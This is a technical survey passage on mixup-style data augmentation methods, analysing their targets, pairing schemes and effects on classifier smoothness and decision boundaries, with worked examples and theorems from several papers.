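The Manifold Mixup paper claims that its method smooths decision boundaries "at multiple levels of representation". It illustrates this with a network trained on two-dimensional spirals, and offers resistance to single-step attacks as evidence that the boundary moves away from the data in some directions. It warns against confusing this with full adversarial robustness, which requires moving the boundary away in all directions. On MNIST, the paper measures the spread of each class's hidden features in networks that mixed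 at one fixed layer. Excluding the largest, the singular values in the first hidden layer summed to 78.7 for the baseline, 66.9 with Mixup and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup. The features of a class therefore varied in fewer directions, but these sums don't measure how fast the features change when the input changes.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of averaging them. With a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication,

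$$\tilde x = M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x',\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y',$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that still comes from $x$. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S^2-FracMix*, describe its purpose as teaching networks to cope with partly hidden objects.

The pasted image is usually nowhere near the line between the two originals. Every pixel comes from either $x$ or $x'$, so

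$$\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2^2+\lVert\tilde x-x'\rVert_2^2=\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2,$$

which puts $\tilde x$ on the sphere that has the segment from $x$ to $x'$ as its diameter. Suppose that two images are a distance $D$ apart and differ equally at every pixel. Replacing a quarter of the area moves the image by $D/2$ and the label by a quarter, whereas Mixup would move the image by only $D/4$ for the same change in label. A network could match every CutMix target without being linear along any of the segments that Mixup uses.

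A random rectangle can also cover the dog's head and leave the lawn, so that the label promises something the picture no longer shows. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, choose the regions by saliency, which they compute from the size of the network's gradient at each location. Their mixed image is

$$\tilde x=z\odot\Pi^{\top}x+(1-z)\odot\Pi'^{\top}x'.$$

The mask $z$ has values between 0 and 1 that average $\lambda$, and the matrices $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ move blocks of each image to new positions. The algorithm first chooses the mask that exposes the most salient content, then moves salient blocks out from behind it, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. Kim and colleagues passed the mixed images to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Its loss was lower on Puzzle Mix images than on images from the other methods they compared, so the mixed labels described the Puzzle Mix images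 better.

Puzzle Mix's objective contains two smoothness terms, but they apply to the image rather than the classifier. One penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, and the other penalises visible seams between neighbouring regions. The paper also states, as background, that Mixup gives models smoother decision boundaries.

Co-Mixup extends Puzzle Mix to several images at once and, according to Islam and colleagues, adds a constraint that keeps the mixtures diverse. S²-FracMix, a 2026 descendant, pastes salient patches, blended with fractal patterns, back into the same image and keeps that image's label. TreemapMix, another descendant (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026), tiles several images into rectangles and uses the rectangles' areas either as label weights or only to rank the classes.

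### Choosing the pairs and the weights

When mixup pairs examples at random, a blend of two examples can land on or near a real example whose label differs from the mixed label. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named this problem manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They treat the conflict as a form of underfitting, since the network can't match both labels. One remedy is to pair examples more carefully.

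Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, draw two groups of $k$ examples and match them one to one so that the total squared distance is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\sigma}\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x_i-x'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a permutation that assigns each member of the first group a partner in the second. The method then blends each matched pair and its labels as usual, so $k=1$ is ordinary Mixup. Finding the best matching takes steps proportional to $k^3$, or $k^2$ per example, which is little computation compared with computing gradients at the group sizes used.

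Suppose the first group has cats at 0 and 1 and a dog at 10, and the second has a cat at 0.5 and dogs at 9 and 11. The matching with the smallest total distance pairs 0 with 0.5, 1 with 9, and 10 with 11. Only one pair contains both a cat and a dog, and they are the cat nearest the dogs and the dog nearest the cats. Random pairing could instead join the cat at 0 to the dog at 11. The blend at position 1 would then have a target of 9% dog, although a real cat is at that point.

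In this example, the matched pair also gives the right slope. If cats have label 0 and dogs have label 1, the target rises by 1 over the distance of 8 between the two points. This slope of $1/8$ is the smallest Lipschitz constant of any function that fits all six labels, so the k-mixup target matches the Lipschitz ideal between 1 and 9. With random pairs, the targets follow several lines with different slopes over the same interval.

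Greenewald and colleagues prove versions of both effects for data in well-separated clusters. For clusters with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the expected share of matches between different clusters is of order $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}/\sqrt{2k}$. With two equally likely clusters and $k=32$, this gives one match in eight, compared with one in two for random pairs. For large $k$, the matches between different clusters connect points on the sides that face each other. Greenewald and colleagues claim that the model then interpolates smoothly between labels in the gap between clusters. Smoothness here means a gradual change across empty space. The theorem guarantees where the training targets lie, but not that a network fits them.

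AdaMixUp, from Guo and colleagues, keeps random combinations but learns which mixing weights are safe. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes two networks that train alongside the classifier. One proposes a range of mixing weights, and the other predicts whether the resulting blend collides with a real example of another class. The training objective adds three losses:

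$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{original}}+L_{\text{mixed}}+L_{\text{intrusion}}.$$

The first term covers the original examples, the second covers the blends that the policy allows, and the third trains the policy to avoid collisions. Guo and colleagues claim local linearity away from the data manifold, the part of input space that real images occupy, but they don't present this as a bound on the slope.

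Mai, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *MetaMixUp*, object that AdaMixUp's extra networks bring many settings to tune. They learn a separate mixing weight $\lambda_i$ for each pair by checking its effect on held-out data. If $\theta^*(\lambda)$ denotes the parameters that result from training with weights $\lambda$, they look for

$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_{\lambda}\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(f(x_j^{\text{val}};\theta^*(\lambda)),\ y_j^{\text{val}}\big),$$

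where the sum runs over $M$ validation examples. Solving this exactly would require training a network to completion for every candidate $\lambda$. They instead take a single training step with a copy of the network, adjust the weights to lower the copy's validation loss, and then train the main network on the adjusted blends. Mai and colleagues do make a claim about smoothness, but it concerns the gradient-Lipschitz constant, not the Lipschitz constant.

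Baena and colleagues address label conflict more simply in Local Mixup, by giving distant pairs less weight in the loss.

### Targets other than mixed labels

All of the methods so far, apart from S²-FracMix and TreemapMix's ranking option, use mixed labels as targets. Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, needed something else, because they wanted to use images without labels. For two unlabelled images $u$ and $u'$ they replace the missing labels with the model's own predictions and minimise the difference between

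$$f_\theta(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)u')\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda f_{\theta'}(u)+(1-\lambda)f_{\theta'}(u').$$

The parameters $\theta'$ are a running average of $\theta$ over recent training steps, which makes the targets steadier. The total loss is $L_S+w(t)L_{US}$, where $L_S$ is the loss on the labelled images, $L_{US}$ is the squared difference above, and $w(t)$ grows early in training.

Verma and colleagues base Interpolation Consistency Training (ICT) on the assumption that images of one class form clusters with few images in between. Two random images probably belong to different classes, so a blend of them probably falls in the sparse region between clusters, where the decision boundary should be. They therefore claim that ICT moves the boundary into low-density regions, and they add a claim about derivatives in their theoretical analysis. In their main experiments they also applied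 ordinary Mixup to the labelled images, but most of ICT's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 remained without it.

*Interpolation-based semi-supervised learning for object detection* (2020) lists MixMatch as a variant of ICT, but the two methods use different targets. As Mai and colleagues describe it, MixMatch guesses a label for each unlabelled image from several altered copies, makes the guess more confident, and then applies Mixup. ICT would keep a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) as it is, while MixMatch would push it towards (1, 0) before mixing. MixMatch's targets still come from the model, but they train it to be confident as well as consistent.

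Infinite Class Mixup starts from a complaint about mixed labels themselves. Mensink and Mettes (2023), in *Infinite Class Mixup*, point out that Mixup enforces linear behaviour only at the level of probabilities, after the softmax. With two classes, a probability of $\lambda$ requires a difference between the logits of

$$\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda},$$

which is 0.85 at $\lambda=0.7$, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. A straight line in the probabilities is therefore a curve in the logits, and it becomes infinitely steep at the two ends. A network that matched every mixed label along a segment between two classes would have a bounded slope there in its probabilities and an unbounded one in its logits.

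Mensink and Mettes mix the classifier instead. The last layer of a network holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class and computes the score of class $c$ as $r\cdot w_c$, where $r$ denotes the features of the image. For blend $i$ of classes $a$ and $b$, with features $\tilde r_i$, the target is a new class with the vector $\tilde w_i=\lambda w_a+(1-\lambda)w_b$. The loss compares each blend with the other blends in the batch:

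$$-\log\frac{e^{\tilde r_i\cdot\tilde w_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde r_i\cdot\tilde w_j}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{\tilde r_i\cdot\tilde w_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde r_j\cdot\tilde w_i}}.$$

The first term rewards image $i$ for matching its own mixed class better than the other mixed classes in the batch, and the second rewards mixed class $i$ for matching its own image better than the other images. A constant output does badly on this loss, because if every image had the same features, each term would average at least $\log B$ for a batch of $B$ blends, or 4.85 for $B=128$. The paper aims for linear behaviour between classifiers and makes no claim about how steep the network may be.

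The probabilistic mixup of 2025 (ProbMix), from *Mixup Regularization*, keeps the mixed labels and changes what they apply to. It runs each original input through the network and combines the two predicted probability distributions, or densities when the output is a number. With log-linear pooling the combined distribution is

$$\tilde p(y)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\,p(y\mid x')^{1-\lambda},$$

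which is the same as averaging the two sets of logits and then applying the softmax. The loss measures how well $\tilde p$ fits the mixed label. If the logits are a linear function of the input, averaging them gives the logits at the averaged input, and the method is identical to Mixup. With any other network, it never evaluates the output at a blend. It therefore places no constraint on what the network does between training examples. This is consistent with the paper's purpose, which is better uncertainty estimates.

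RegMixup changes the target least. According to Mensink and Mettes, it adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary one:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y).$$

The first term keeps the original examples in training for any $\alpha$, so the mixing can be much stronger. They use $\alpha=20$, as the method's inventors did, and about 95% of the mixing weights then lie between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Method | What it mixes | Pairs and weights | Target | Stated aim, including any claim of smoothness |
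|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Whole inputs | Random | Mixed labels | Linear behaviour, fewer oscillations |
| Manifold Mixup | Hidden features | Random, at a random layer | Mixed labels | Smoother decision boundaries |
| CutMix | Rectangular patches | Random | Labels weighted by area | Recognising partly hidden objects |
| Puzzle Mix | Salient regions | Random pairs, optimised mask | Labels weighted by mask | Mixed images that match their labels |
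| Co-Mixup | Salient regions of several images | Optimised for saliency and diversity | Mixed labels | Diverse mixtures |
| S²-FracMix | Salient patches of one image, with fractals | Random within the image | Original label | Variety without mixing classes |
| TreemapMix | Several whole images, as tiles | Random areas | Labels weighted by area, or a ranking | Accuracy and calibration |
| k-mixup | Whole inputs | Matched groups, random weight | Mixed labels | Smooth change of label between clusters |
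| AdaMixUp | Whole inputs | Learned range of weights | Mixed labels | Local linearity without label conflict |
| MetaMixUp | Whole inputs | Random pairs, one learned weight each | Mixed labels | Link to the gradient-Lipschitz constant |
| ICT | Whole unlabelled inputs | Random | Mixed predictions | Boundary in sparse regions, smaller derivatives |
| MixMatch | Labelled and unlabelled inputs | Random | Mixed labels, some of them guessed | Learning from unlabelled images |
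| Infinite Class Mixup | Whole inputs | Random | Mixed classifier vector | Linear behaviour between classifiers |
| ProbMix | Predictions at the original inputs | Random or nearest neighbours | Mixed labels | Better uncertainty estimates |
| RegMixup | Whole inputs, plus the originals | Random, strong mixing | Mixed labels and original labels | Strong mixing that keeps the originals |

### Mixed labels and mixed predictions

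The choice of target affects slopes more than the choice of images or pairs. Unlike a mixed label, which is fixed by the data, a mixed prediction changes with the model, so the model can reduce the loss by changing its outputs at the two ends instead of in the middle. In the simplest case, the label is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, the loss is squared error, and all mixing weights are equally likely. The table gives the average loss on the segment for four functions in this case. The last column compares the mixed outputs at the two ends with the mixed labels, a simplified form of ProbMix.

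| Function | Steepest slope | Loss with mixed labels | Loss with mixed predictions | Mixed end outputs against mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 1/2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| $1000x$ | 1000 | 332,667 | 0 | 332,667 |
| Step from 0 to 1 at $x=1/2$ | Infinite | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |

When the target is a mix of the model's own predictions, a constant function, a gentle slope and a line of slope 1000 all have zero loss. Because a constant function has no linearity gap anywhere, ICT needs the separate loss on labelled images to learn anything. Using mixed labels as the target penalizes both the constant function and the steep line. A loss that compares only the mix of the outputs at the two endpoints does not penalize the step function, because the jump lies between the training points.

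A Taylor expansion shows why consistency leaves the slope free. Let $\Delta=u'-u$ and ignore the running average $\theta'$. To second order, the linearity gap is

$$f(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)u')-\big[\lambda f(u)+(1-\lambda)f(u')\big]\approx-\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\nabla^2 f(u)\,\Delta.$$

The gradient appears in both the prediction at the blend and the mixed prediction, so it cancels. ICT therefore penalises curvature and higher derivatives along the segment, as its theorem states, but not the first derivative.

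Verma and colleagues nevertheless argue that ICT acts on derivatives of all orders when the model is confident about the unlabelled images. Write a two-class prediction as $f=\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $h$ is the score before it. Then

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert=f(1-f)\,\lVert\nabla h\rVert.$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 when the probability $f$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99, so higher confidence flattens the probability as long as the score $h$ doesn't steepen too quickly. They tested this by deliberately lowering the model's confidence on two-dimensional data and report that the results agreed with the theory. The flattening comes from the logistic curve rather than the consistency loss, and it leaves $h$ as steep as before.

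Mixed labels do constrain the slope. Take an original example $x$ that the model fits exactly, and a blend that contains a small share $s$ of another example $x'$. The model's output changes by about $s\,\nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)$ and the target changes by $s(y'-y)$, so matching the target requires

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)=y'-y.$$

This equation fixes the slope in the direction of $x'$, and a similar one has to hold for every other training example at once. On CIFAR-10, each class score would have to satisfy 49,999 such equations at each training image, but its gradient has only 3,072 components. In general no gradient satisfies them all, so a network trained with Mixup can only fit its targets approximately.

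## The classifier that minimises the Mixup loss exactly

In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues worked out which classifier minimises the Mixup loss when the model can represent almost any function. On a finite training set, this classifier fits every training label but can be discontinuous. Minimising the Mixup loss therefore doesn't by itself bound the classifier's slope.

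### An average over segments

Suppose that blends of several different pairs land on the same point $x$. Their targets may disagree, but a function has only one output $p$ there. If $\bar t$ is the average target, the average cross-entropy at $x$ is

$$-\sum_k \bar t_k\log p_k,$$

which is smallest when $p=\bar t$. The Mixup-optimal output at $x$ is therefore the average of the mixed labels of all the segments that pass through $x$. Each segment counts in proportion to how densely its blends fall near $x$. When all mixing weights are equally likely, a segment twice as long spreads its blends twice as thinly and counts half as much.

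To make this exact, Chidambaram and colleagues average over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ and then let $\epsilon$ shrink to zero. For any distribution of $\lambda$ that is symmetric about one half, the output for class $i$ before the limit is

$$h^i_\epsilon(x)=\frac{\xi^{i,i}+2\sum_{j\ne i}\xi^{i,j}_\lambda}{\sum_q\Big(\xi^{q,q}+2\sum_{j\ne q}\xi^{q,j}_\lambda\Big)}.$$

Here $\xi^{i,i}$ is the probability that a random pair has both examples in class $i$ and that its blend falls inside the ball. The term $\xi^{i,j}_\lambda$ covers pairs with the first example in class $i$ and the second in class $j$, with each blend weighted by the first example's share $\lambda$. The denominator makes the outputs sum to 1. For a finite training set the limit always exists, and no continuous function has a lower Mixup loss. The formula applies only on the segments, and the loss does not constrain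 the output elsewhere.

### Three points on a line

We again use the points 0, 1 and 2, in classes 1, 2 and 1. We draw both members of each pair at random, with replacement, and make all mixing weights equally likely. Each of the three segments between different points then gets 2/9 of the draws, and the remaining third pair a point with itself.

Two segments overlap between 0 and 1. On the short one, from 0 to 1, the class-1 target at $x$ is $1-x$, and the blends have density 2/9 per unit of length. On the long one, from 0 to 2, the target is 1 throughout, and the density is 1/9. The average is

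$$\frac{\frac29(1-x)+\frac19\cdot 1}{\frac29+\frac19}=1-\frac{2x}{3}.$$

This falls from 1 at $x=0$ towards 1/3 as $x$ approaches the middle point. The middle point is paired with itself in 1/9 of the draws, and the blend is then always the middle point. A blend of two different points equals the middle point with probability zero. The optimal class-1 probability at the middle point is therefore 0, so the function jumps from 1/3 to 0 and back.

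The Lipschitz ideal, $\lvert x-1\rvert$, puts the decision boundary 1/2 away from the middle point. The Mixup optimum has a slope of 2/3 almost everywhere, gentler than the ideal's slope of 1, but its slope is infinite at the jump. The optimum crosses 1/2 at $x=3/4$, so its decision boundary is only 1/4 away from the middle point.

A continuous function can't jump, but it can approximate the jump with a narrow spike. Without a spike, an output of 1/3 at the middle point adds $\frac19\log\frac32\approx0.045$ to the loss. A spike down to 0 removes most of this excess, and a narrower spike removes more. The Mixup loss therefore has no continuous minimiser on these data, although steeper and steeper continuous functions can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest value.

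A larger $\alpha$ changes the picture near the middle. The blends of 0 and 2 then crowd around 1, while the blends of neighbouring points crowd around 0.5 and 1.5. In a small window around the middle point, 2/9 of all draws have the target class 1, and the 1/9 that pair the middle point with itself have the target class 2. The average class-1 probability in the window is

$$\frac{2/9}{1/9+2/9}=\frac23,$$

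so a model that can't make an exception for a single point misclassifies it. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for a window of any width, some $\alpha$ is large enough to cause this error. For a window reaching 0.1 to either side, $\alpha=25$ is enough.

They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on the three points. Such a network is continuous. The table compares its class-1 probabilities with those of the Lipschitz ideal.

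| | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ideal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network, $\alpha=1$ | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| Network, $\alpha=32$ | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| Network, $\alpha=128$ | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

At $\alpha=1$ the network's output at the middle point lies between the isolated optimum of 0 and the value of 1/3 on either side. At the two larger values of $\alpha$, the network misclassifies the middle point, and its output there approaches the predicted 2/3.

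This failure can occur without strong mixing. With ten points in a row, networks trained at $\alpha=1$ also failed to fit the labels, both when the points alternated between two classes and when each point had its own class. Mixup pairs a given point with itself in only 1 of 100 draws in this set, compared with 1 of 9 in the three-point set, so the blends that land near it carry more weight. Standard training didn't completely fit the alternating labels either, so that case was hard even without Mixup.

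### Two segments that cross

In the three-point example, the optimum is steep because one training point lies between two others. A steep optimum can also arise far from any training point. This happens when class 1 is at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, class 2 is at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and all mixing weights are equally likely. Blends along the vertical segment have target class 1, and those along the horizontal segment have target class 2. The segments meet only at the origin, where the average target is $(1/2,1/2)$.

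The Mixup-optimal class-1 probability is therefore 1 at $(0,0.01)$ and 0 at $(0.01,0)$. These points are $0.01\sqrt2\approx0.014$ apart, so the slope between them is about 71. For points ten times closer to the origin, the slope is about 707, and it grows without limit as the points approach the origin.

The labels themselves require far less. The nearest points of different classes are $\sqrt2$ apart, which forces a slope of only $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. For a point $(u,v)$, the function

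$$\frac12+\frac{\lvert v\rvert-\lvert u\rvert}{2}$$

fits all four labels with exactly that Lipschitz constant. Its values at the two points near the origin are 0.505 and 0.495. The added segments alone make the Mixup optimum steep.

Segments often cross in the plane, but in three or more dimensions, two segments without a common endpoint generally miss each other. If all such pairs miss, a function can match every mixed label exactly, though it has kinks at the training points and so no gradient there. Segments that miss can still pass close to each other. If we add a third coordinate to the cross and raise the horizontal pair to a height of 0.01, the function must still output 1 at the origin but 0 at the point 0.01 above it, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100. The four training labels alone still require only 0.71. The Mixup targets here permit a finite Lipschitz constant, but the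 smallest gap between segments limits how small it can be.

### When the optimum behaves well

Chidambaram and colleagues rule out the three-point failure by requiring that no training point lie on a segment between two others if either endpoint belongs to a different class from that point. Under this condition, the Mixup-optimal classifier fits every training label and is continuous at every training point.

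The cross satisfies this condition because none of its four points lies between two others. Its optimal classifier is continuous at those points but discontinuous at the origin. The theorem covers only the classifier's behaviour at the training points and does not bound its slope elsewhere.

A second theorem concerns the distance to the decision boundary. It applies to a point $x$ that lies on one or more segments, none of which joins two examples from outside class $i$. If $x$ is nearer the class-$i$ end of every segment through it that joins class $i$ to another class, the Mixup-optimal classifier assigns $x$ to class $i$ and is continuous there. Such a point can be as far from class $i$ as half the distance to the nearest other class, which is the largest radius that any classifier can guarantee at every training point.

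The theorem doesn't give a guarantee for every point within this distance. In the three-point example, half the gap is 1/2, but the boundary is only 1/4 from the middle point because the long segment runs through the space in between. More seriously, the theorem covers only points on segments, and an attacker can choose points off them.

In two dimensions, the segments between many points cover much of the area between classes, and the theorem describes reasonably well what networks do there. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on the two-moons data, in which two noisy crescents curve around each other. They trained a network with 500 hidden units and averaged the decision boundary over ten runs. With the crescents 0.5 apart, standard training produced a nearly straight boundary that separated them almost entirely by their horizontal coordinate. Mixup with $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=1024$ produced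 a strongly curved boundary that followed the crescents. When they reduced the separation to 0.1, standard training also captured more of the curvature.

For image datasets, checking every segment against every image would take too long, so they estimated how close the blends come to a conflict. They reduced each dataset to a fifth of its size and drew one training pass of blends with $\alpha=1024$, which are nearly all midpoints. They then measured the smallest Euclidean distance from any blend to an image of a class other than the two mixed.

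| Blends compared with | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 11.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Test images | 11.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |

A conflict between a blend and a training image at distance $\epsilon$ forces a misfit only if the model can't change its output quickly enough to fit both. This happens when $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/L$, where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, a class probability can change from 0 to 1 over a distance of 17.7 with a slope of only 0.056. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that deep networks have large estimated Lipschitz constants and can fit both. Their explanation of why Mixup still fits the training images therefore relies on the network's output being able to change quickly.

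The distances are optimistic, since the smallest distance over all pairs could be much lower. A fifth of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 training images, which form about 50 million pairs, and one pass samples only about 10,000 of them. The measurement also leaves out some violations of the condition, such as an image of a cat that lies between images of another cat and a dog.

The training results still agree with the conclusion. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 50 passes on each of the three collections. Even at $\alpha=1024$, its accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1% of the accuracy from standard training. This counts against Guo and colleagues' suggestion that strong mixing hurts accuracy on these collections through label conflict.

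It is surprising that a network learns the original images at all in this setting. When each pass draws as many pairs as there are images, an image meets itself only about once per pass in the whole collection. Nearly everything else the network sees is a midpoint. A further theorem shows that the midpoints at least contain the necessary information. For six or more points drawn from a distribution with a density, the set of all midpoints determines the original points with probability 1. If one knows which midpoint belongs to which pair, recovering a point is easy:

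$$a=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{a+c}{2}-\frac{b+c}{2}.$$

The theorem covers the harder case in which one doesn't know. Chidambaram and colleagues don't explain why gradient descent finds the right classes so fast, and leave that question to future work.

### Remedies for label conflict

In Local Mixup, Baena and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by a weight $W_{ij}$ that depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

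$$L_{\text{local}}=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x_{ij}),\tilde y_{ij}\big).$$

They tried three rules for weighting pairs of examples. The first gives weight 1 to pairing an example with one of its $K$ nearest neighbours and 0 to all other pairs. The second gives weight 1 to pairs closer than a threshold. The third makes the weight decay exponentially with distance. To save computation, they apply the rule within each training batch.

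In the three-point problem, a threshold between 1 and 2 removes the segment from 0 to 2 and leaves the two short ones. The average of their targets is $\lvert x-1\rvert$, so the optimum of Local Mixup is the Lipschitz ideal. This requires a threshold that separates harmless pairs from harmful ones. On the cross, the two same-class pairs are 2 apart and the mixed pairs are $\sqrt2$ apart, so a threshold between these values also removes the harmful crossing.

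Baena and colleagues analyse one-dimensional inputs in more detail. With uniform mixing weights, the set of segments covering a point doesn't change between two neighbouring training points, and the target on each segment changes linearly, so the optimum is linear on every such interval. Their formula counts all covering segments equally, though longer segments have a lower density of blends. On the three points it gives $1-x/2$ instead of the exact $1-2x/3$.

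They also state that this piecewise-linear function is continuous, which isn't true in general, because the number of covering segments changes at a training point. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 with class-1 labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, the average of the interpolated labels over the covering segments tends to 2/3 as we approach the point 1 from the left and to 1/2 as we approach it from the right.

The same analysis shows a real smoothing effect in one dimension. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers and each one mixes with its $K$ nearest neighbours on either side. Under equal counting, $2K$ segments end at a given point, and another $K(K-1)/2$ pass over it. The point's own label then has a weight of

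$$\frac{2K}{2K+K(K-1)/2}=\frac{4}{K+3}$$

in the optimal output. With $K=1$ the function fits every label, and with $K=37$ each label contributes only a tenth of the output at its own position. If the labels are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the output is at most $8\sigma^2/K$ for large $K$. On a repeating pattern of labels, the output tends to their overall mean.

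Mixup flattens the function here because many segments overlap and their targets average out. Baena and colleagues note that such explicit contradictions between targets need not occur in higher dimensions.

They tested Local Mixup on two noisy, intertwined spirals, where a long segment often crosses the wrong spiral. Over 1,000 runs, both Mixup and Local Mixup had lower error than standard training. Error was lowest with a threshold below the first quartile of the distances between points, so most of Mixup's pairs were useless or harmful. On image datasets, the hard cut-offs did no better than Mixup, and only the exponential weights improved on it. Some long segments therefore seem to help on images, even if others conflict with real data.

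Another remedy keeps every blend and corrects its label. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, estimate a density $\hat p_c$ for each class, which measures how likely an input is under that class. They give a blend $\tilde x$ the label

$$y^{\text{gen}}_c=\frac{\hat p_c(\tilde x)}{\sum_k\hat p_k(\tilde x)}.$$

A blend of two class-1 points that lands in the middle of class 2 is then labelled class 2. Because the estimates can be wrong, the final target is a weighted average of this label and the ordinary mixed label, with the weight chosen by cross-validation.

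To measure the harm from conflict, Sohn and colleagues use the three-point example shifted to $-1$, 0 and 1. They restrict the class-1 probability to $\lvert x\rvert/2\theta$, capped at 1, which puts the decision boundary at distance $\theta$ from the middle point. With squared error and uniform mixing weights, they report an optimum of $\theta=7/16$ for Mixup and $1/2$ after removing the conflicting blends. Working through the loss they define gives a larger effect. Added over the three kinds of pair, it is proportional to

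$$(1-2\theta)^2+\theta,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=3/8$. The conflict moves the boundary towards the middle point either way.

Mixup can greatly reduce accuracy in low dimensions. On data made of four circles in two classes, accuracy fell from 91.3% with standard training to 57.7% with Mixup. It also fell slightly on their version of the moons data, from 98.7% to 97.0%, so a boundary that follows the shape of the data doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. They then took seven small data sets from OpenML, a public repository, and discarded every blend whose nearest real example had a different label from both of the examples used to make the blend. Logistic regression became more accurate on six of the seven.

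Sohn and colleagues found a second problem, which remains even when no labels conflict. A softmax model with linear scores produces an S-shaped probability curve along a segment, while Mixup trains it towards a straight line. The model can approximate that line only if the scores at the two ends differ little, and this pulls the weight vectors of the two classes together. In their example with three points at corners of a square, Mixup gave a gentler slope than standard training but put the decision boundary closer to the data. S-shaped labels put the boundary as far from the data as possible. On real data, S-shaped labels helped only modestly, raising accuracy on 47% of 133 OpenML data sets and lowering it on 36%.

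GenLabel beat Mixup on 55% of 82 data sets and lost on 35%. Sohn and colleagues had selected these data sets because the density estimates fitted them well. The gain on image data sets was marginal.

### Linear models

A linear classifier can't have spikes or discontinuities, and in several settings Mixup doesn't change its decisions. Chidambaram and colleagues consider two-class classification with cross-entropy loss and a score $w\cdot x$ without an intercept. The maximum-margin classifier has its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. If all the training points are equally far from that boundary, Mixup gives $w$ the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier, for any mixing distribution symmetric about one half.

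The proof starts with one example from each class, with scores $u$ and $-v$. Exchanging $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ swaps $u$ and $v$ without changing the loss. The loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, so $u=v=k$ at that minimum for some $k$. If the training points are linearly independent, one weight vector can give every positive example the score $k$ and every negative example the score $-k$, which minimises the loss on all opposite-class pairs at once.

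Pairs within a class complicate this slightly, because their loss keeps falling as the scores grow. If one class is larger, its pairs carry more weight in the total loss, and the two classes end up with scores of different magnitudes. The exact result therefore requires classes of equal size.

Standard training also reaches this direction, because gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction. The two classifiers differ only in scale. Standard training keeps increasing the scores without limit, while Mixup with uniform mixing weights and equal classes stops at about $\pm3.5$, a confidence of 97%. Mixup therefore gives a smaller Lipschitz constant but exactly the same adversarial examples.

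The requirement that all training points be equally far from the boundary is demanding. For $n$ points from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, it holds with probability at least $1-2/n$ when

$$d>10\,n\ln n+n-1.$$

This means about 4,700 dimensions for 100 points and about 5.5 million for 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions.

*Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without needing so many dimensions, by averaging the loss over all possible training sets. For two Gaussian classes with opposite means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance proportional to $\Sigma$, the weight vector that minimises the expected Mixup loss is a positive multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which is the direction of the best classifier for such data. Mixup's targets therefore don't tilt the boundary.

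With squared error the equivalence is exact for any data set. Let $r_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i-b$ be the residual of a linear function on example $i$. Because the function is linear, its residual on a blend is the blend of the two residuals, and

$$\big(\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j\big)^2=\lambda r_i^2+(1-\lambda)r_j^2-\lambda(1-\lambda)(r_i-r_j)^2.$$

Write $R$ for the ordinary mean squared error, $\bar r$ for the mean residual and $c=\mathbb E[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$. The average of $(r_i-r_j)^2$ over all pairs is $2R-2\bar r^2$, so averaging both sides gives the identity that *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* proves:

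$$R_{\text{mix}}=(1-2c)\,R+2c\,\bar r^2.$$

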